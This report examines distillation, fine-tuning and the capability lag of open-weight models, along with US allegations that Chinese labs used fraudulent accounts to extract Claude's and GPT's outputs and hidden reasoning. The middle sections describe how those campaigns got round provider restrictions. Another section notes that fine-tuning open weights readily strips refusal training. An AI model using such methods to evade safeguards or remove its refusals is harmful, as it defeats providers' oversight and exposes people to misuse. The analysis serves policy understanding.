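# Distillation, fine-tuning and the gap between open and closed AI models

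## Open weights, distillation, fine-tuning and the capability gap

A modern AI model is, in practice, a file holding a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Each one sets the strength of a connection in a neural network, and training adjusts them to improve the network's outputs. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini are closed. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). Some companies make both kinds. OpenAI and Google have released smaller open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed.

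The closed frontier consists of the most capable closed models available to the public at a given date. It excludes the stronger models that developers have not released. Open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by months rather than years. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, put the average lag at four months in early 2026. People disagree about why the lag is so short and whether it indicates how dangerous an open release would be.

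### What a download permits

Customers use a closed model through its provider's service, so the provider can filter and log their requests and the model's replies, close their accounts or withdraw the model. These controls don't apply to someone who has downloaded a model's weights. They can run the model on their own machines, even offline, which suits organisations whose data may not leave the premises. They can inspect the values the network computes while producing an answer, as some safety research requires. They can also change the weights and share the modified copy.

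Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which releases open-weight models itself, so their account is not motivated by hostility to openness. The developer can no longer see who uses the model, spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. It cannot force a fix, because a copy on someone else's machine changes only if its holder installs the update. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them once others have copied them.

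Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source, although people often use the two interchangeably. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

The size of the largest open models limits who can use them in practice, a barrier that smaller models don't have. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, holding it in memory takes 2.8 terabytes, far more than any desktop computer has. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse risk from the very largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

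### How developers train a model

Developers start training a model by cutting an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and developers adjust its weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. They repeat this across trillions of tokens in a process called pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information about the world, but it tends to continue a text and will not reliably answer a question.

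Everything after that is post-training, and two of its methods matter most here. In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep training the model to predict tokens, but on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to imitate those answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns from its own attempts. It tries a problem many times, an automatic check tests each attempt (for example, whether the number matches or the code passes its tests), and training makes the token sequences that passed more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer and needs no checkable solution.

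Supervised fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning because it increases the number of problems the model can solve at least occasionally. A problem that the model fails on all sixteen of its attempts gives no reward and so teaches it nothing, whereas two successes in sixteen give it something to build on. The developer can later add the improved model's solutions to its successor's training data.

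### Where another model's outputs can enter

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The report *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls on the practice, identifies four points in the training pipeline where a teacher can help.

The simplest form of distillation uses synthetic examples. A developer sends the teacher a large batch of prompts and keeps the replies as training data, for pre-training or supervised fine-tuning. These datasets have grown quickly. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert puts Stanford's Alpaca dataset from 2023 at about 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, at about 10 billion.

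Current models write out long step-by-step reasoning before they answer. A student model trained on these reasoning traces is trained on the method as well as the answer, so closed services have mostly stopped returning the full traces. Some developers have tried to trick the services into revealing them, Lambert notes, while others have turned to open-weight teachers, whose traces anyone can read in full.

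A teacher can also clean data by removing duplicates, junk and faulty reasoning from material that the developer already has, in which case the student may never train on a sentence that the teacher wrote. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task, and those grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. A few lines of code can check a sum, but only a capable model can judge some harder tasks. CNAS gives the example of translating a whole codebase into another programming language with every feature intact.

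In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 piece in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert points out that reinforcement learning needs attempts from the model being trained, so a teacher model cannot supply them, and that generating them takes most of the computation. He also doubts that using the best closed models as graders contributes much. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, he calls such grading messy and too expensive at scale, and says distillation contributes mainly to supervised fine-tuning and the phase just before it. CNAS does not rank its four routes. Which route contributes most matters because developers can more easily do without a teacher that only supplies a starting point than one that grades every attempt.

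Distillation is not improper in itself. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some sell tools that let customers do the same. US officials and companies use the term "adversarial distillation" when the provider has not authorised the access, for example when the developer used false accounts or got round a ban on its country. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of this. CNAS's definition is narrower because it also requires that a foreign adversary, or a firm under its jurisdiction, benefit. The training step is the same whether or not the provider has authorised the access.

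### The 2015 method, and why text alone rules it out

"Distillation" originally had a stricter meaning. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one small enough to run with little compute. They noticed that the probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers contain information. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good image model assigns a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". Hinton called this information, which is missing from the label "BMW" alone, "dark knowledge", according to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*.

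The difficulty is that a confident teacher squashes the interesting probabilities almost to zero, where they have next to no influence on training. The remedy was to soften them. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class $i$, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the logits for dog, cat and car are 10, 6 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.004%. At $T=4$ they become 69%, 25% and 6%, which gives the student a clearer signal that this dog looks much more like a cat than a car.

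Training then minimises a weighted average of two terms:

$$L = w\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-w)\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's probabilities, $q$ is the student's and $y$ is the correct label, with the temperature in the superscript. $H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$ is the cross-entropy, which for a fixed target $a$ is smallest when $b = a$. The first term therefore trains the student to match the teacher's softened probabilities, and the second trains it to predict the correct label. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with considerably less weight on the second term. Softening scales the first term's gradients by roughly $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the terms roughly constant when the temperature changes. After training, the student runs at $T=1$.

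The method worked well on a standard test of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20. The team then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had learned about them only from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to other digits.

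A language model is a classifier of the same kind that runs once per token, with its entire vocabulary as the classes. The 2015 idea carries over directly. Write $s$ for the prompt and $u_{<j}$ for the text before position $j$, and the student should match the teacher's probability for every vocabulary item $k$ at every position:

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_j \sum_k p(k \mid s, u_{<j})\,\log q(k \mid s, u_{<j})$$

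A service that returns only text does not supply $p$. It supplies one token per position, the one the teacher picked, which we can write $\hat{u}_j$. The inner sum collapses to a single term:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_j \log q(\hat{u}_j \mid s, \hat{u}_{<j})$$

That is exactly the loss of supervised fine-tuning, as Lambert derives. Even if a service shared its probabilities, they would be awkward to use, because token-by-token matching requires the student and teacher to split text into tokens in the same way, and models from different companies usually don't.

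The original method is mostly used within companies that own both the teacher and student models, or with an open-weight teacher. The term "distillation" now mostly refers to training on model-generated text. Interconnects prefers to call this synthetic data, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the current usage as, strictly, an abuse of terminology.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls training on a fixed set of another model's text the dominant approach, and explains that the student never encounters its own errors during training. At run time, one error puts the student in an unfamiliar context, where another error is more likely. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions that a novice will rarely reach. In on-policy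 distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Those scores are the teacher's probabilities, so this method can't be used with a text-only service either. It can be used with an open-weight teacher, which gives open developers some reason to learn from one another's models.

### What happens to a model after release

Fine-tuning after release means continuing post-training where the developer stopped, which anyone with the weights can do. It can teach a model medical vocabulary or a minority language, but also to stop refusing dangerous requests, because refusal is largely a product of post-training.

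Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of hardware, so most people train an adapter instead. They freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation, the change to each large weight matrix is the product of two much smaller matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. The finished adapter is a small file that anyone with the original model can add to it.

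Removing safeguards takes little expertise or money, according to CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, which counts thousands of "uncensored" variants of advanced open models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training. Some closed providers also sell fine-tuning, but they run the jobs on their own machines and can refuse them.

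A model's ability also depends on how people use it. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through further training, better prompts, tools or more computation at run time. The same model may fail a programming task when given only a prompt, but complete it when it can run code, read the error message and try again. The software that lets it do this is called scaffolding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that capability gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size. A benchmark score on release day therefore measures the weights with one particular set-up, and other people may later find a better one. This is also true of closed models, so elicitation does not necessarily narrow the gap between open and closed models. But a closed provider can respond to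 what its users discover, while the developer of an open model can respond only in its next release.

### Two ways to measure a gap

Take an invented capability scale and an invented year, in which today is October.

| Month | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 88 |
| May | 110 | 95 |
| September | 130 | 95 |
| October | 130 | 110 |

The backward-looking gap is the time since the closed frontier first reached the best open model's current level. Closed models reached that level, 110, in May, so as of October the gap is five months. The forward-looking gap is the time open models will need to reach the closed frontier's current level, 130. If they reach it next July, the gap will be nine months. Some writers, including scaling01, count from the closed model's release, which would make it ten. The forward-looking gap is a forecast, and published figures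 for "the gap" are nearly always backward-looking.

Past and future lags differ whenever the pace of progress changes. In the hypothetical year, closed models gained 10 points between January and May and 20 between May and September, so a past lag of five months became a future lag of nine. A lag in months also doesn't show how much models improved during those months.

Even the backward-looking figure involves a choice, because models come out at intervals and their scores seldom match exactly. Suppose that October's open model had scored 115. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, computes the gap as $D - T$, where $D$ is the open model's release date and $T$ is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. Here $T$ would be September, giving a gap of one month, although September's closed model scored 15 points higher. Counting from the last closed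 model the open one had overtaken gives five months. scaling01 reports both ends of the range and also fits smooth lines through all releases.

The scale itself often comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from many separate benchmarks. Each benchmark gets a difficulty $d$ and a slope $a$, each model gets a capability $c$, and a statistical fit chooses the values that best reproduce the observed scores:

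$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(c-d)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models can be compared on this scale without having taken all the same tests, but a single number for each model averages over its skills. On cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

Some people judge the risk of an open release by how far the model trails the closed frontier. They rely on the idea of marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. They argue that a weaker open model cannot add much risk if a stronger closed one has been on sale for months. However, the closed model came with filters, logs and an owner who could switch it off, and people can run an open model without these safeguards.

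Two questions remain. The first is whether distillation keeps the gap small by letting open models benefit from each closed advance. CNAS thinks that Chinese firms would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not helping them, while Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, grants that it gives a model a good start in reasoning but considers its wider effect oversold. The second is whether the gap, whatever its cause, is a measure of danger.

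## The case that distillation keeps open models close

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the argument that distillation keeps the gap small is largely about China. Its proponents are mostly American and include Anthropic, the White House science office and the Washington think tanks CNAS, SCSP and the America First Policy Institute (AFPI). SCSP works on technological competition with China, and AFPI is close to the Trump administration.

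### How one closed release could help many open models

When a stronger closed model comes out, other developers gain a better teacher. It answers hard problems correctly more often, so a student model trained on its answers starts reinforcement learning from a higher level. CNAS describes a cycle in which each such gain also raises the starting point of the developer's next model.

Distillation also saves computing power, which Chinese developers lack because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Generating long worked solutions takes a lot of computing power. A developer that gets them from Claude or GPT uses Anthropic's or OpenAI's chips for that work and keeps its own for training. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne,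 2026).

Good training data is scarce in China too. CNAS notes that the country has a less developed industry for expert-written data and practice environments for reinforcement learning, which US developers buy from firms such as Scale AI and Mechanize. Kevin Xu, who visited Chinese labs for his newsletter Interconnected, met a team that had tried domestic data vendors and given up on them because of poor quality. He thinks this pushes some labs towards distillation.

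The last step matters most for open models. Once one developer publishes the weights of a model that learned from Claude, other developers can train on that model's outputs without an Anthropic account, in any quantity and with its full reasoning traces. By this argument, one successful campaign can help developers who have never used Claude.

It also follows that the student should stay behind its teacher. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, as quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had themselves distilled an OpenAI model, similarly warned in a 2024 paper that relying heavily on the method could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

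### The campaigns that US companies have disclosed

Anthropic published the most detailed company account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on February 23, 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a June 10 letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that this campaign ran from April 22 to June 5 and used almost 25,000 accounts. By that account, it averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day.

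| Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use in multi-step tasks | February 2026 |
| Alibaba-linked operators | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, multi-step reasoning with tools | June 2026 |

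DeepSeek, the best known of the four, had by far the smallest campaign, but its requests show what a developer can get from a service that hides its reasoning. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led there. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could be used as rewards in reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that closed models contribute much as graders, but DeepSeek evidently thought the idea worth trying. Anthropic also describes developers who use Claude to write tens of thousands of new reinforcement learning tasks, which the student model must still attempt itself.

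The MiniMax campaign gives the best evidence that developers value each new teacher model. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, presumably because it expected the newer model's answers to be more useful. Anthropic did not report how much the switch improved MiniMax's model.

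OpenAI and Google have made similar reports with fewer figures. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told a House committee in February that it had seen evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", including by new and disguised methods. It also described operations that had moved beyond just collecting replies and combined synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on ranked answers. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models, but did not say who was behind it. Earlier, in 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security.

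CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI puts the entire supervised fine-tuning dataset of R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, at 6.4 billion tokens. But most of the 16 million exchanges were MiniMax's. If DeepSeek's were of average length, they contained between one and four billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. Interconnects cautions that volume is a crude measure of impact, because training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse.

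### How far the companies' figures can be trusted

Every count in the table comes from Anthropic. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from October 2026, gives a combined total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, and describes the figures as a provider's allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic says that it matched network addresses and request metadata, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its February post includes an approximate sample prompt but no logs that an outsider could check.

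Even an accurate count of exchanges might include some ordinary use. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese programmer who only wants help with code also has to go through a reseller. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work, according to US security agencies. Anthropic says distillation looks different from ordinary use because variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

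Anthropic has commercial reasons to publicise all this. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune about the company's planned share listing, linked the dispute with Alibaba to the question of whether Anthropic can defend its lead. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls on chips. Rapid Chinese progress looks like evidence that those controls have failed, unless it came from distilling American models. Anthropic says that rivals' advances depend "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It adds that extraction at scale also needs advanced chips, which would be another reason to restrict them. The privacy group EPIC said of the earlier accusations against DeepSeek that everyone involved had incentives to portray the company's success as a violation, whether or not it was one.

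These interests are a better reason to doubt the claim of dependence than to doubt the counts. Anthropic can count the exchanges in its own records, but it has to infer how much they helped its rivals because it cannot see their training runs.

### The US government's case

The White House adopted the companies' account in a memorandum dated April 23, 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, Asia Times reported. He did not name any companies.

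Kratsios made a weaker claim about the results than CNAS does. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he wrote that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, though they can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) highlights his argument that abilities acquired this way may not last as US companies get better at detecting the campaigns.

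If Kratsios is right, distillation narrows the measured gap more than the real one. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman similarly warn against overestimating what Chinese developers can do independently. They compare the present with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States. They also concede that how much capability distillation transfers is unclear and disputed, and that Chinese companies make advances of their own.

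CNAS and Anthropic worry more that distillation transfers real abilities, including dangerous ones, without the teacher's safeguards. Both accounts could hold for different skills, since a student might learn to program well from its teacher and learn little else. On Kratsios's account, a good score overstates an open model's ability, while on CNAS's it may reflect an ability that someone could misuse.

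The strongest official statement of this view is a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published on September 8, 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also dispute DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure, saying it leaves out the true cost of the data.

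The agencies' account is impressively detailed, but some of it cannot be right as written. They say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 had been available since January. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, which may explain some of the other entries, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so anyone can collect its outputs without a false account.

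The agencies' argument for the word "core" is also weak. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and say that distillation makes development much faster and cheaper, without giving a figure for either. Extensive use shows that the companies find the outputs valuable, but not what their models would have been like without them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) raises a similar problem, that the agencies say the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns but present no direct evidence that it directed them.

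Reuters has produced evidence independent of the accusers. Its journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and reported in November 2026 that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In the 2024 project from Shanghai Jiao Tong, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used plans from GPT-4o to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents.

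These papers are strong evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. But they describe fairly narrow projects, often with small student models, that the researchers were willing to publish. They provide little evidence of how much the largest Chinese models have gained from Claude or GPT. According to Reuters, a US official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

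### What China has answered

Chinese officials have denied the accusations and defended distillation. The embassy in Washington called the April memorandum's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". At talks in Chengdu in July, according to a US official, Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

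The Commerce Ministry gave both answers when US officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released on July 16. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the ministry says that the accusations lack evidence and that many US companies distil Chinese models themselves. It also points to the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases, presumably because that would leave no time to learn from the newer American model. But distillation can be done in supervised fine-tuning, which comes after pre-training and takes much less time. MiniMax needed only a day to change teacher models, so a short interval does not rule out distillation.

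Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) develops the charge of a double standard. It points out that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna also learned from the outputs of GPT models, and attributes the American campaign to companies' anxiety about recovering enormous investments. Its example of an American company distilling a Chinese model is weaker, because the company fine-tuned the model instead. Cursor, a US maker of programming tools, built its Composer 2 by further training the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor did not disclose this at first, but it did not need to deceive Moonshot to get access.

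None of the six companies named in the September advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that China's foreign ministry did not address the specific allegations either, such as which models each company used or how it disguised its requests. The better argument in the denials is that the disclosed campaigns, even if they happened, do not explain China's progress.

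### Whether a steady lag points to distillation

AFPI's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) observes that since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. Mahmood thinks "a few-month cycle from distillation attack to Chinese release" explains this better than independent innovation does, and that the American lead of about seven months might otherwise be far larger. His reasoning seems to be that independent research succeeds at irregular times, so the lag should vary a lot, whereas a company that copies every release will always be behind by however long copying takes.

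When Mahmood wrote in April 2026, the lag had been steady for little more than a year. But the gap in capability grew during that period, from about three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in January 2025 to about nine in November, according to SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's chart. SCSP shares Mahmood's concern about distillation, but says of the same chart that "convergence does not establish causation".

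There is also a simpler explanation for a steady lag, which Epoch AI has put forward: a steady ratio of computing power. Suppose that a model's capability depends on the effective computing power behind it, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Let the leaders' effective computing power $C(t)$ grow at a constant rate $g$, and let the followers always have a fraction $r$ of it. The followers then have today what the leaders had $L$ years ago:

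$$rC(t) = C(t-L), \qquad L = \frac{\ln(1/r)}{g}$$

No term in $L$ changes over time. To take invented figures, if effective computing power grows tenfold a year and the followers have a fifth as much as the leaders, they will always be about 8.4 months behind, even if they never see the leaders' output. If distillation doubles what the followers get from their computing power, the lag falls to about 4.8 months and stays there. A constant lag is therefore compatible with a large contribution from distillation, a small one or none.

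Mahmood's argument would be stronger if the ratio of computing power, $r$, were falling. CNAS says that it is, and that export controls have given China a "large and growing" deficit. A falling $r$ should lengthen the lag, so if the lag stays constant, something must be offsetting the decline. That could be distillation, but it could also be faster improvement in the followers' own algorithms, or a decision to devote more of their scarce chips to their best models.

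CNAS faces the same difficulty in interpreting the skills of Chinese models, which come closer to American models on practical programming tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this pattern if programming is easier to distil. As CNAS acknowledges, the pattern could be explained equally well by companies with limited resources concentrating on the skills customers pay for.

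## The case that open developers would keep up mostly on their own

The leading sceptics accept that Chinese companies train on the outputs of Claude and GPT, but dispute how much it matters. Helen Toner runs CSET and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she calls distillation a clear boost to Chinese AI but thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers can follow American ones so quickly. Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu, who toured the Chinese labs in spring 2026, hold similar views. Lambert has a stake in the matter, since he helped build the open Olmo models partly from other models' outputs, and he argues against restricting the practice.

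### Why a model has to learn from its own attempts

The sceptics' main argument is about reinforcement learning. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, takes a group of the model's attempts at one problem, say 16, and scores each by comparing its reward $r_i$, which is 1 or 0, with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the 16 attempts succeed, each success scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Training therefore makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

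A teacher's solution is a poor substitute for one of the student's own attempts. It contains a good route to the answer but none of the mistakes the student tends to make, and half of the method consists of making those mistakes rarer. It also causes problems for GRPO's calculation, which multiplies each score by the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. GRPO limits the update when this ratio is far from 1, which works well if the writer was the same model a few steps earlier. A closed service doesn't reveal the teacher's probability, which would often be far from the student's anyway.

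Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that using outside solutions directly in reinforcement learning made training unstable. Supervised training on such solutions beforehand avoided the instability but often limited what the model gained from reinforcement learning afterwards.

Lambert and Brand also say in *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, that a developer could once get very close to the frontier by scaling up supervised fine-tuning. A million Claude transcripts would have been very useful then, but they say the strongest abilities now come from reinforcement learning. Training recipes that Lambert has summarised fit this account. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had one supervised stage before reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and multi-step tasks, and Z.ai's GLM-5 had three successive rounds of reinforcement learning.

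Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks instead that distillation helps more as reinforcement learning grows, because Chinese developers can have the best closed models grade their own models' attempts. Lambert and Brand reply that a large run can include 20 to 40 million attempts. If each had 50,000 tokens, for illustration, the grader would have to process one to two trillion tokens, several times Lambert's estimate for all the traffic in Anthropic's February disclosure. Closed models are also slow enough to delay the run. Interconnects says DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader looks like a small team's experiment. A developer could avoid most of the cost, though, by having Claude grade a sample and training a cheaper grader on the results.

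The argument that each closed release helps open models improve also depends on stronger teachers producing stronger students. Lambert says researchers have repeatedly tried and failed to show this for reasoning. The best public dataset of reasoning traces still comes from QwQ-32B, an old open-weight model from Alibaba, and newer teachers have not reliably produced better students. Lambert suspects the Chinese labs have worked out techniques that academics haven't, which would explain MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model.

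Florian Brand, his co-host, adds that if distillation explained the quality of the best open models, anyone could match Kimi K3 or GLM by training on their outputs. Nvidia has tried something close to this. Its latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, yet in July Lambert and Brand ranked no American company among the top five open developers. This is good evidence that distillation isn't enough to match the best open models, but it doesn't show whether a company already good at reinforcement learning would fall behind without distillation.

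A student model can also overtake its teacher, contrary to what Bessent supposed. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

### What R1-Zero proved

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason without a teacher's worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model straight from pre-training, with the reinforcement learning method GRPO and no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed a required layout that separated the reasoning from the answer. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

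The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, up from 15.6% before training. Its score rose to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from 16 attempts. During training, its reasoning grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of either.

R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It was also weak at writing and open questions, because its training covered only problems with checkable answers. For R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples in a readable, conversational style, then added a reward for keeping to one language and further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, by Epoch AI's figures, only two points more than R1-Zero. In mathematics,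 at least, the initial examples seem to have improved the presentation more than the reasoning.

This result showed what was possible under favourable conditions. The base model could already solve about one AIME problem in six, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. DeepSeek had also trained it on web text, which by 2024 included a lot of chatbot output. AIME answers are numbers, which a program can check instantly. The campaigns against Claude mostly sought skills such as long programming jobs with tools, where each attempt takes longer and success is harder to check.

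### Other ways to catch up

Toner divides what a rival might want from an AI company into the models themselves, algorithms, data and hardware. Distillation helps mainly with data, but algorithms can spread in other ways. An algorithmic secret may fit in a single sentence, and researchers often take such secrets with them to new employers. Rivals can work out others from public information. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Knowing that something can be done also helps, because a team can then commit people and chips to it with less fear of wasting them.

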